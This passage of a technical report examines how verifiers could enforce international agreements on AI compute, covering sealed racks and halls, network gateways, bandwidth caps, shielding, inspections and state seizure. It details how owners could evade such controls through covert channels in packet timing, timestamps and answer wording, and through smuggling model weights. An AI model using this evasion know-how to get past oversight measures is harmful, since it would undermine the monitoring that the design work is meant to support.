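Co-packaged optics would also deprive verifiers of a convenient place for their own equipment. With plug-in optics, they could supply a module that encrypts or records traffic, or one with a stronger transmitter to make up for the light a splitter removes. With a co-packaged switch, they would have to attach their equipment to the fibre, where a splitter still works if the receiver gets enough light.

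### Co-packaged products in late 2026

Co-packaged switches are now in commercial use. On 16 November 2026, Lambda announced that Nvidia's switches connected more than 10,000 GPUs at its Quebec site. The table also draws on StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*, Broadcom (2025) and a TrendForce market report carried by I-Connect007.

| Product | Capacity, terabits a second | Status |
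|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Quantum-X Photonics, InfiniBand | 115 | Running customers' work in Quebec |
| Nvidia Spectrum-X Photonics, Ethernet | Up to 409.6 | In full production; shipping to selected partners by July 2026 |
| Broadcom Bailly, Ethernet | 51.2 | Limited shipments |
| Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Davisson, Ethernet | 102.4 | Announced as shipping in October 2025 |

Plug-in modules are likely to remain common. DIGITIMES's *Competing Paths in Data Center Optics* (2026) describes XPO, a denser plug-in design from Arista Networks that is easier to maintain and could reach mass production in 2027. A rule for governed compute should therefore allow for both designs.

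These co-packaged products are all scale-out switches. Converting signals to light inside the accelerator package would matter more for tamper boundaries. Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026) reports that Lightmatter showed an accelerator tray with co-packaged optics at an industry summit in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* places Nvidia's move to optical NVLink in 2028.

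If an accelerator's fastest external link left the package as light, the board would carry no electrical version of the signal to probe. That would strengthen a package boundary but weaken the case for a rack boundary, because scale-up links would no longer be limited to copper's reach of about two metres.

Counterpoint Research's *From Blackwell to Feynman* (2026) says Nvidia plans to use the same optical hardware in its InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches. Inspectors could apply what they learn from one switch family to the others, but a hidden flaw in the shared hardware could affect all three.

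### Security in Ultra Ethernet and UALink

Two industry standards include encryption for networks that combine equipment from different makers. Ultra Ethernet covers mainly scale-out networks, and UALink covers scale-up links.

Version 1.0 of Ultra Ethernet, published in June 2025, has an optional security layer that encrypts and authenticates packets between endpoints, which are usually network cards. Endpoints that work together form a secure domain and can share one key, from which they derive the keys for individual senders. This saves each card from storing a separate key for every partner in a large cluster. But an attacker who extracts the shared key from one card may be able to read or forge traffic throughout the domain.

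StorageReview's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 Switch Series* lists compliance with the Ultra Ethernet specifications among the switch's features. Traffic through the switch may still be unencrypted, because encryption happens at the endpoints and the owner can leave it off.

UALink 1.0, published in April 2025, supports up to 1,024 accelerators in a pod. Its security layer, UALinkSec, encrypts data between accelerators so that customers do not have to trust the links or switches in between. The switches could therefore stay outside the tamper boundary, provided they did not have to add up gradients.

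As with Nvidia's link encryption, either standard could support a connection limit only if the owner did not control the keys. The governed card or accelerator would also have to refuse unencrypted connections.

### Bandwidth caps and low-communication training

Simple hardware can cap how much data crosses a boundary each second. If a sealed rack has only one 10-gigabit port, it can exchange at most 1.25 gigabytes a second in each direction, whatever software the owner runs. An inspector can check the limit by counting ports and confirming their speed.

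As calculated earlier, with a cap of 1 gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte exchange of updates between racks would take almost 17 minutes. A model with 500 billion parameters has an update of that size at 16 bits per parameter. If each rack held a full copy of the model, took 10 seconds per training step and exchanged updates after every step, the racks would spend nearly all their time waiting.

An owner can avoid most of that delay by exchanging updates less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for about 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, also sends each number in only 4 bits and spreads the exchange over time so that training can continue during it.

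If the rack stops during each exchange, the share of time it spends computing is:

*H* × *s* ÷ (*H* × *s* + *U* ÷ *B*)

Here *H* is the number of steps between exchanges, *s* the length of a step, *U* the size of the update and *B* the cap. The table applies this to the rack above, assuming it can send and receive at the same time.

| Time between exchanges | Computing time, 16-bit updates | Computing time, 4-bit updates |
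|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1% | 4% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 80% |
| 500 steps | 83% | 95% |

To bring the last figure below 10%, the verifier would have to lower the cap to about 5.6 megabytes a second. By the earlier estimate, a rack of 72 accelerators needs about 30 megabytes a second to answer users. A cap low enough to stop this kind of training would also stop the rack from serving users at full output.

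In low-communication training, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the owner may need more computation to reach the same quality. But the method already works for fairly large models. In November 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens across several continents. Covenant-72B, released in 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens using machines connected over the internet.

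By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations to train. That is eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, but about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

Caps on communication between sealed units are weaker when the units are larger. Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8 terabytes for the 500-billion-parameter model. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough to hold a full copy, so it can train for a long time on its own. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least 13 servers exchanging data during every step. Capping each server's communication would slow that training severely.

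A verifier who wants to prevent joint training should therefore limit the size of the unit as well as its outside bandwidth. For a full Rubin rack, the verifier would need records as well as the bandwidth cap, to check whether outgoing data consists of answers to users. O'Gara and colleagues expect better decentralised training to weaken cluster-size limits and workload checks most, and licences and location checks less.

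## The sealed hall as the boundary

A wall around the hall encloses every rack, switch and cable, so the accelerators can exchange data at full speed over ordinary equipment. Technicians can also replace a failed accelerator without breaking the outer seal. But those technicians work for the owner, so a verifier has to monitor what people do in the hall as well as the data and equipment that leave it.

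### The digital perimeter

Harack and colleagues describe four forms of digital perimeter, a barrier that no data can cross unnoticed. All four require strict control over the people and equipment that come in, and inspectors who check the hardware inside for other ways to communicate.

| Form | What crosses the wall | What it needs besides physical controls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Files that couriers carry in and out | Suppression of stray signals; separate delivery of keys | The hall cannot serve users online |
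| Recorded network | Ordinary traffic, while the verifier receives a hash of it | A recorder on every link; storage for the originals; somewhere to check samples | It exposes a forbidden transfer only afterwards |
| Enforced encryption | Data locked with keys from both parties | Gateways that neither party can alter; private keys that stay secret | Nobody outside can read the output until both parties agree |
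| Recording and encryption together | Locked data, with a hash of it | Everything the recorded network and enforced encryption need | It has the costs of both |

With an air gap, one courier could bring an encrypted file and another could bring its key. The sender can encrypt the key so that only one machine in the hall can decrypt it, so a thief who stole both deliveries still could not read the file. But the air gap makes the hall hard to check, because the verifier's cameras and alarms cannot send data outside. Harack and colleagues think a wired facility may be easier to monitor, since the parties can agree exactly which messages may leave.

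The best form depends on what the hall produces. A company that answers users' questions all day needs a recorded network, because users must be able to read the answers. Enforced encryption suits a hall that trains models, because a finished model can be held until the verifier approves it. An air gap suits military or research work that can tolerate slow deliveries.

Harack and colleagues warn that even a verifier who inspected all the traffic would not know its full meaning. An owner could hide a message in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, where it would look like noise. They therefore recommend combining a perimeter with other checks when the verifier needs to be very certain.

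### A gateway for the uplink

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026 is a detailed design for a recorded network. It sits just inside the hall, after the point where incoming data loses the encryption that protected it on the internet and before the internal network distributes it to servers. The gateway can therefore hash readable data. Outgoing data passes through it as follows:

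1. A device called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could have chosen freely. It sets padding to zero and fills other fields with random numbers.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets.
4. A device that the prover trusts re-times the hashes before they leave, so that the hash processor cannot send secrets to the verifier through their timing.
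5. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's device sends. The prover can recompute the hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the re-timing device did not change them.

The two parties do not need a processor that they both trust. To produce the random numbers, each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one party chose its number at random.

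The schedule in step 2 matters because an owner could encode data in the traffic pattern. A 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in each 10-millisecond batch. Varying the number of packets would transmit about 19 bits per batch, or 1,900 bits a second. Changing their order could transmit far more, up to about a gigabit a second if every packet belonged to a different connection. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix how many packets each connection sends per batch and the order in which the connections send them.

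An owner could also cut answers short on purpose and blame faulty hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a hall with 200,000 accelerators. If the owner chose where the answer stopped in each case, those choices could carry about 1,000 bits of hidden data a day. The owner might hide far more, 40 megabits a second, in the wording of the answers, which is still the largest gap in the design.

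The gateway does not restrict hidden messages coming in, so an owner could disguise instructions to a secret program as ordinary prompts. It prevents the export of large results but not secret computation inside the hall. It depends on guards and inspections to ensure that the hall has no other connection, and it cannot detect undeclared hardware elsewhere.

Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a 100-gigabit link. Other researchers, however, have built an active warden that runs at the full speed of such a link. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

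### Signals that bypass the gateway

Data might also leave the hall without using a monitored cable. In its May 2026 study, MIRI considers radio waves, light, sound, vibration, power wiring, cooling water and people carrying storage devices. Blocking every possible signal would be extremely expensive, so MIRI examines how a verifier could limit how fast hidden data escapes.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets a maximum rate for any channel:

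*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *SNR*)

Here *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *SNR* is the signal power divided by the noise power. The verifier can reduce the capacity by weakening the signal or adding noise.

MIRI calculates two targets for the signal-to-noise ratio. To limit the capacity to 1% of the bandwidth, the ratio must be no more than 2^0.01 − 1, or about 0.007. That is −22 decibels, with noise about 144 times as strong as the signal. To allow only 1 kilobit a second through a band 1 gigahertz wide, the capacity must be a millionth of the bandwidth, which requires a ratio of −62 decibels, with noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

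The study's formula counts the full benefit of both shielding and jamming (deliberately adding noise), but the study's radio jammers are inside the metal enclosure. The wall would weaken the jamming noise as well as the hidden signal, so a receiver outside could get a better signal-to-noise ratio than the formula predicts. The formula is a better fit for signals between racks, where a metal sheet can weaken a signal before it reaches a jammed receiver.

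MIRI considers a few kilobits a second tolerable. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits per parameter, would take more than three years, and copying a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years. The rate is also far too low for accelerators to exchange ordinary training updates.

The limit looks less safe for a large hall divided into many enclosures. Splitting 100,000 accelerators into groups of 576 gives about 174 enclosures. If each leaked 5 kilobits a second and the hall's outer wall did not stop the signals, together they could send out the 70-billion-parameter model in about a week by each sending a different part.

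Short results are also much easier to smuggle than models. With a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, each token takes about 18 bits, so a single 5-kilobit-per-second channel could carry roughly 280 tokens a second, faster than anyone can read. A hidden user could receive answers from a forbidden model even though the model could not leave the hall. To prevent this, a verifier also needs evidence of what the accelerators are computing.

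### Shielding eight racks

MIRI's example puts several layers of protection around a group of eight NVL72 racks:

- A sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the group. Air, coolant and cables pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends.
- Metal sheets and air gaps separate the racks, and flexible mounts keep vibrations out of the floor.
- Jammers produce noise that the verifier can predict and the owner cannot. The verifier's receivers subtract this noise, or listen during brief pauses.
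- Filters on the power cables remove most signals, and added noise covers the frequencies that the filters let through.
- Coolant falls through open air into a clear plastic tank. This interrupts sound and electrical signals and would expose a hidden cable.
- The verifier's equipment converts outgoing light into electrical signals and back, which removes anything hidden in the properties of the light.
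- A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills through it from below.

Inspectors would also look for parts that an accelerator server has no reason to contain, with X-rays or by taking some servers apart.

MIRI estimates that the materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million a rack, that is about 0.1–0.5% of the hardware's price. Equipping 174 groups would cost roughly $6 million to $26 million. Power filters are likely to be the largest expense, and their price in mass production is hard to predict.

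Guards and inspections could easily cost more than the materials. Destroying ten racks to examine their parts would cost up to $40 million each time. The study is also based on three weeks of desk research, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement to want a prototype that experts have tried to defeat. The figure of less than 1% is therefore a reason to build a prototype, but it is not yet reliable enough to budget from.

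### Gates, cameras and inspectors

Nuclear agreements provide the main precedent for physical control. After the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams could concentrate on vehicles large enough to carry a missile. An inspector at a data hall would have to look for much smaller things, since an accelerator fits in a bag and a memory card can hold a one-terabyte model. Guards would have to search people and keep personal electronics out.

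Civil nuclear safeguards rely on more than gates. Ansari lists the IAEA's accounts of declared material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. An inventory of accelerators could serve the same purpose as the accounts of nuclear material, but accelerators leave nothing like the radioactive traces that environmental samples can detect, so the inventory and the cameras matter more.

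According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states allowed it, and more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Ansari agrees that periodic inspections are feasible now, but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites an assurance framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring, but its developers do not consider that level feasible yet.

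Cankaya suggests in his system overview that cameras and guards continuously monitor the outer perimeter, everyone who enters or leaves, the equipment those people touch and the cables to the verifier's devices. Inspectors would check seals, sensors and optical parts at random. Neither side would trust a processor the other had made, even after inspecting it, because a small change to its circuits can be almost impossible to find.

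Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be needed most when the hall first opens. Inspectors would then return for random checks, when the verifier suspected a violation, and when the owner wanted to change the hardware. But owners change hardware often. At a 5% yearly failure rate, about 14 of 100,000 accelerators would fail every day, so a large hall would probably need inspectors on site permanently. They could also collect the broken units.

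A permanent staff would be cheap compared with the hardware. It takes about five people to fill one guard post around the clock, so six posts would need 30. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $4.5 million a year, about 0.1% of the $4.3 billion price of 100,000 accelerators at $43,000 each. Monitoring the same accelerators in hundreds of small halls would cost far more, because every hall would need its own guards.

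The owner also has reason to fear the inspectors, who could steal secrets or plant devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that owners already risk having their employees bribed. It suggests that owners physically limit what the verifier's devices can send out. Cankaya proposes that the sensors guarding against hidden signals send only an alarm. He also suggests that owners could require inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch one another.

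Alarms will sometimes be false. An owner who can blame every alarm on a fault has much less reason to fear detection, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms and agree beforehand on how investigations will escalate. This is especially important in a busy hall, where people and carts would constantly disturb radio sensors.

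### Data centres in shipping containers

Armed forces may refuse to reveal where their AI hardware is. Harack and colleagues suggest putting it in standard shipping containers, which a state could move and hide among ordinary freight. Both parties would inspect the hardware at a shared facility and seal the container with sensors inside. The owner could then take the container anywhere, as long as it kept sending signed reports. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection.

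The reports would travel through the owner's network, which would disguise their origin. This conflicts with location checks based on timed replies, so a container of this kind cannot also prove which country it is in. A verifier could still locate containers by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and comparing the times at which their sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk.

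A container full of modern accelerators would also be hard to hide because it would need a large power supply and give off a lot of heat. Eight GB200 racks use almost a megawatt. Smaller containers would be easier to hide but would provide less computing power.

Repairs are also difficult, because each one means a trip back to the inspection facility. Spare accelerators would make these trips rarer, and sharing the spares among several racks helps a little. At a 5% yearly failure rate, a container of 576 accelerators would need about 122 spares, or 21%, to have a 95% chance of lasting four years, while a separately sealed rack of 72 would need 26%.

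Harack and colleagues call the idea speculative. It might work best under an agreement that allowed containers only to run finished models and kept training in large halls at known sites. The verifier would then have less to check in the containers, and a state that broke the agreement would put its most important training sites at risk.

### Two years on the seabed

The best evidence that a sealed data centre can run without repairs comes from Microsoft's Project Natick. In spring 2018, Microsoft lowered a steel tube with 864 servers 117 feet to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. The tube was about the size of a shipping container and contained dry nitrogen. Nobody opened it for two years, and operators took failed servers offline instead of repairing them.

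The underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick* page. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that six of 855 servers failed underwater in just over 25 months, compared with eight of 135 on land, or about 0.3% and 2.8% a year. Because there were only 14 failures, the true failure rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to almost 30 times the rate underwater.

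If the yearly failure rate of accelerators fell eightfold, from 5% to about 0.6%, a sealed rack of 72 would need 4 spares instead of 19 to stay shut for four years. But the trial tested servers from 2018, and today's accelerator racks are much denser and hotter, with thousands of high-speed connections that can fail.

Microsoft attributes the result mainly to the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and to the absence of people who might knock components. DCD reports that Microsoft also cited the steady temperature outside the tube. The published results do not separate these causes. A hall where technicians work every day can have a steady temperature, but the technicians would need breathing equipment to work in nitrogen. The trial therefore supports sealed containers or unstaffed rooms more than ordinary halls.

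Nitrogen could also serve as an alarm. Opening a door would let in oxygen, which a cheap sensor could detect. An intruder could avoid triggering the sensor by building an airlock around the door, but that would take time and be easy to see on camera.

Microsoft no longer operates any underwater data centres. Noelle Walsh, who runs its cloud operations, told DCD that the project had worked and that the company would apply the lessons elsewhere.

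### When the host state seizes the hall

If a state expelled the inspectors, disconnected their sensors and took control of a hall on its territory, the verifier would learn of the breach immediately, but the walls and cameras would not stop the accelerators from working. If all 100,000 accelerators were in Rubin racks and ran at 40% of their listed training speed, they could perform 10^25 operations in about four hours and 10^27 in about 17 days. Other states would have to respond within days to prevent a large training run.

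A short online comment, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, argues for relying on detection when GPUs are kept in something like a military base, because noticing a breach there is much easier than preventing one. The tamper protection on the hardware would then only have to slow the attackers. The comment assumes that attackers would need months to make the GPUs useful, but today's accelerators would work immediately. A delay that long would require strong protection on the hardware itself.

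The table shows what a state would gain by seizing a hall with different protections.

| Protection | What the state gets | What the protection requires |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, guards and cameras only | Working accelerators, along with any models and keys in the hall | No changes to the chips |
| Erasing memory, drives and keys | Working accelerators without the models | Enough time to finish erasing |
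| Licences issued from abroad | Accelerators that work until their licences expire | Chips that enforce licences |
| A building anchor that loses its key | Accelerators that stop within seconds | Chips bound to the anchor |
| Destruction of the chips | Scrap | A destructive device in every unit |

Erasure is the easiest of these to add to existing hardware, and Harack and colleagues suggest it for shared verification centres. Each party might reserve the right to wipe or destroy any device there that can store data. This would protect secrets, but a state seizing its own company's hall probably already has copies of the models and mainly wants the computing power.

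With a building anchor, departing inspectors could shut down the whole hall by erasing one key. A state planning a seizure would therefore try to capture the anchor first. The anchor could require fresh approval from abroad every day, so a state that captured it could run the hall for at most a day. But a lost connection could then also stop a hall whose operator had followed the rules, so the parties would need a backup route for approvals.

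Harack and colleagues compare three arrangements for issuing licences. If the prover runs the licensing system while the verifier monitors it, the prover can leave the agreement and keep using its hardware. If the verifier runs it, the prover has more to lose by leaving, but the verifier could also shut down a rival's hardware for political reasons. Two rivals might accept this if each had the same power over the other, as in nuclear deterrence. In the third arrangement, several parties share control, and a licence needs more than one approval.

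For accelerators without such controls, the main protection is to put them out of reach of the state most likely to break the agreement. Harack and colleagues propose neutral data centres that the prover and verifier control jointly, possibly in a third country. A state that left the agreement would lose access to any hardware it had placed there. Rivals could move their hardware there in equal steps, so that both would have more to lose by breaking the agreement.

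The third country could seize the hall too. Harack and colleagues think a small centre used only for verification would give its host little power, but a hall with $4.3 billion of accelerators is much more tempting to seize. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states can gain leverage over foreign owners that would be hard to undo. They may gain it without using soldiers, because local law can let them demand data or order a company to change how it operates.

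Distance does not protect a hall from attack either. Brookings reports that Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East and interrupted their power. Fire suppression systems caused further water damage. An attacker can stop a large cluster by disabling its cooling or transformers. Other states could therefore use force to stop a seized hall, at the risk of war.

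Dividing the hardware among several countries would limit what any one of them could seize. With 25,000 accelerators in each of four countries, a state that took one hall would need about 66 days to perform 10^27 operations, which would give other states more time to respond. But the verifier would have to guard four sets of gates, and the owner could no longer train one model across all the accelerators over short, fast links.

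## Combining several boundaries

A state that seizes a hall gains less if the accelerators inside also need licences, because it then has to defeat the chips' protections as well as the hall's. But a second boundary costs money, and it adds little if an attacker can defeat both with the same method.

### What a second boundary adds

A second boundary can detect things the first cannot. A sealed package protects an accelerator's signing key, but it takes something like a recorder on the hall's uplink to show where the accelerator's results go. Harack and colleagues suggest adding power, heat, sound and vibration sensors, each with its own root of trust. An owner who falsified one set of readings would then have to falsify the others to match. However, more sensors also create more ways for secrets to leak. Power readings taken 1,000 times a second can reveal data even from a GPU in protected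 mode, although averaged readings are much safer.

One boundary can delay an attacker after another has raised the alarm. The sensor has to be outside the obstacle, or the attacker will already be through when the alarm sounds. The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues takes its response times from US rules for intelligence facilities. Guards have 5 minutes to respond if secret material is in the open and 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. A rack enclosure that takes 10 minutes to open would delay an attacker long enough for a 5-minute response but not for a 15-minute one. In governed compute the guards may work for the attacker, so the response has to come from the verifier's inspectors or from hardware that erases its own keys.

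**Continuity.** One boundary can stay closed while technicians have another open for repair. This matters most for racks, which need frequent repairs.

### Nested gateways

Harack and colleagues propose recording traffic at the edge of each pod and again at the edge of the building. Suppose a sealed rack sends a file to the internet. The rack's gateway sends the verifier a hash of the file, and the hall's gateway does the same when the file reaches the outer wall. If the owner has altered only one gateway to leave the file out, the other gateway's record still lists it, and the two records don't match. The owner therefore has to defeat both gateways to hide the transfer.

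The comparison works only if both gateways hash the same unit, such as a complete file. If equipment between them splits or repackages the data, the owner has to account for those changes.

An owner also needs to defeat only one of the many rack gateways. If each of 1,390 gateways has a 0.1% chance of a faulty installation, there is a 75% chance that at least one is faulty. An owner who found it could run the forbidden work in that rack, leaving the hall's gateway as the only remaining safeguard.

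Harack and colleagues warn that physical access would greatly weaken this scheme. Someone who carries a drive out of the building bypasses both gateways.

The gateways could also encrypt data. If each level used one key from the prover and one from the verifier, a thief would need four keys to read a copied file. But combining cryptographic systems can create new weaknesses. To check recorded traffic, a verification centre must be given the key to decrypt it. If that key were also the chip's permanent private key, handing it over would expose the chip's identity. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest a separate key for each workload.

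### Keeping tools away from the chip

Petrie and Aarne argue that even a chip with its own enclosure may need a larger one around it, because the outer enclosure makes it harder to get tools to the chip. The benefit depends on the tool. A focused ion beam works inside a vacuum chamber, so the attacker has to take the package to the machine. By the earlier estimate, disabling enough of Petrie's on-die security blocks would take about seven months. An outer boundary could expose such an attack just by showing that a package was missing, even if it could not resist a skilled attacker.

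Equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage is small enough to bring to the server, but the attacker has to connect it near the chip. If the server is sealed, the attacker has to open the server before they can attack the chip.

This argument applies to a covert attacker, who has to put the chip back before anyone notices. A smuggler can take the chip to a laboratory abroad and leave the outer enclosure behind, so against smuggling the inner boundary has to be strong enough by itself.

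### Independent layers and shared causes

If two layers each miss one breach in ten, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1% of breaches (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose half of each layer's misses come from a cause that affects both. That cause is present in 5% of breaches, and both layers miss all of those. Each layer also misses about 5.3% of the other 95%, which brings its total to 10%. Both miss the same breach in another 0.3% of all breaches (0.95 × 0.053²). Altogether, about 5.3% of breaches, or one in 19, get past both layers.

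| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| One-tenth | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

When half of the misses share a cause, a third layer with the same weakness helps very little. Removing the shared cause from two layers would cut the misses by about four-fifths.

Shared causes also matter across a fleet. An owner who wants to steal 1,000 accelerators has to open at least 14 racks. If each breach had an independent 10% chance of going unnoticed, the owner would have almost no chance of opening all 14 undetected. But if there is a 5% chance that every rack's sensor has the same exploitable flaw, the owner has at least a 5% chance of doing so.

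These calculations assume that misses are random, but a capable attacker would prepare. Cankaya points out that an owner could test attacks in secret on a copy of the system and use only the reliable ones. He also says that cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. By that rule, raising detection from 94.7% to 99% hardly changes the decision of an owner who doesn't know which attacks will work. An owner who has already found a flaw common to both layers faces almost no risk, so the average detection rate won't deter them.

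| Shared cause | How it defeats several layers | How to separate the layers |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor's signing keys | A thief can sign false firmware for chips, sensors and gateways | Use different vendors, or require signatures from two parties |
| One inspection team | A bribed team can report every seal intact | Send different teams to check seals and review records |
| One power supply | An outage silences cameras and sensors together | Fit separate batteries, and investigate any silence |
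| One firmware flaw | The same attack works on both gateways | Use separately written code on different processors |

The SL5 draft applies this principle to links between buildings by requiring at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues count suppliers as different if different companies make the devices, but that definition alone would not exclude two products that contain the same chip or software library. Cankaya sets a stricter rule for the computers that would check a prover's records. He wants at least three, with different hardware, software and supply chains, and very little shared code.

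Diversity can add complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations, according to the US government control on which SL5 bases this rule. Petrie and Aarne also note that each additional maker of Guarantee Processors is another whose processor could be compromised and sabotage the chip.

### What to do when one alarm sounds

A verifier with two sensors can act when either gives an alarm or wait until both do. The table assumes 1,390 racks with two independent sensors each. Each sensor misses 10% of breaches and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each year.

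| Rule | Breaches missed | False alarms across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Only one sensor | 10% | 14 a year |
| Act on either alarm | 1% | 28 a year |
| Act only on both alarms | 19% | About one every seven years |

If a single sensor could trigger the destruction of a $3.1 million rack, false alarms would cost about $43 million a year. It would make more sense to send an inspector when either sensor raises an alarm and destroy the hardware only when both do. That would catch most covert tampering at a tolerable cost. But an openly defiant state would need to defeat only one sensor to save its accelerators.

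### Which layer should carry the weight

The flexHEG design and the system that Cankaya proposes at MIRI both use several layers, but they differ in which layer the others depend on.

| | FlexHEG | MIRI design |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | An enclosure around one or more accelerators, with a Guarantee Processor inside | Guarded premises, with recorders on the network |
| Role of seals and chip keys | Essential | Helpful, but never the only defence |
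| Attacker | Covert; also openly defiant if the enclosure can disable the chips | A state and its companies, cheating covertly |
| Intended deployment | At large scale by 2027 | Within weeks or months, using existing technology |
| Acceptable added cost | About 1–2%, or up to 20% with high-level support | Under 10%, ideally under 1% |

Part of the disagreement is about whether rivals can trust the same chip. Cankaya thinks they almost certainly cannot. He says nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He also cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon. The circuit layout stayed the same, and the change was nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In his design, each side therefore uses its own computers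 and checks the other's results.

Petrie and Aarne are more optimistic because a Guarantee Processor can be much simpler than an accelerator. They suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Reconfigurable chips are another option, since their regular structure may make changes easier to spot. These measures would make a hidden flaw harder to insert, but judging by the altered-silicon attack, scans could still miss one.

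FlexHEG deals better with open defiance, if its enclosure is strong enough. If a state expels the inspectors, guards and recorders cannot stop it from using the accelerators, but an enclosure could disable them.

Cankaya's design could be deployed sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that hardware built into accelerators would take at least 3.7 years to displace older chips, so only added-on versions could meet their 2027 target. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, plus another four years to deploy them widely. Cankaya sets "weeks or months" as a requirement for the system, but no one has demonstrated that schedule. Still, guards, cameras and seals already exist, so a verifier could start with them while the recorders were being developed.

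These designs can be used together. Petrie and Aarne say seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt, and suggest layering different kinds of tamper protection. An agreement could begin with guarded halls and add stronger chip enclosures as owners replaced their hardware. The guards would have to remain until the new enclosures had survived serious attempts to break them.

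### Repairing one accelerator in a layered site

In a hypothetical guarded hall, each rack holds 72 accelerators and has a verifier's seal and radio sensors. Each accelerator works only with the host in its own tray. If one accelerator fails, the technician replaces the whole tray of four.

| Stage | Who acts | What is open | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The operator tries a remote restart | Nothing | The rack's monitor logs the silence; the tray's power use falls |
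| Request | The owner names the rack, tray and chip; the verifier approves the visit | Nothing | Signed request and approval |
| Entry | A technician and an inspector enter together, with an approved tray | Hall door | Gate log and search record |
| First check | The inspector examines the closed rack | Nothing | The seal and radio pattern match the last visit's |
| Exchange | The inspector breaks the seal; the technician swaps the tray | One rack | Camera footage; the hall's gateway keeps recording |
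| Restart | The verifier challenges all 72 accelerators | One rack | Signed replies from 68 old chips and four new ones |
| Closing | The inspector checks the interior and fits a new seal | Nothing | New seal photograph and radio measurement |
| Removal | The inspector takes the old tray to a jointly run facility | Hall door | The gate log shows one tray in and one out |

No single record proves that nothing else changed. The first check covers the time since the previous visit, and the signed replies show that the other 68 accelerators are still there. But neither those replies nor the new radio measurement would reveal a small device added during the exchange. Only the inspector and the cameras cover that period, so the cameras need a clear view of the open rack.

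The broken accelerator needs its own chain of custody, because it cannot sign a reply and an owner might substitute scrap for it on its way out. The inspector should therefore stay with the tray until both sides have identified and destroyed the failed package. The three working accelerators can return to the approved stock after testing.

The hall's protection has to stay in place while a rack is open. If each of the 27 or so weekly rack visits estimated earlier took two hours and none overlapped, some rack would be open almost a third of the time. Camera repairs and gateway updates would often coincide with an open rack unless the parties scheduled them around the rack visits.

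### Requirements for a whole site

The SL5 draft, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, covers measures that take years to prepare, so that AI companies have the option of SL5 security by 2028 or 2029. The assumed attacker is a state operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on this standard and on RAND's standard for a lower level, SL3, at its workshop on AI data centre security.

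In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes that an operator should also be able to prove to outsiders how a whole data centre is set up and what it is running. Aarne would extend attestation from individual chips to the entire site and combine it with physical security that third parties can check.

| Level | SL5 draft | Aarne's proposal |
|---|---|---|
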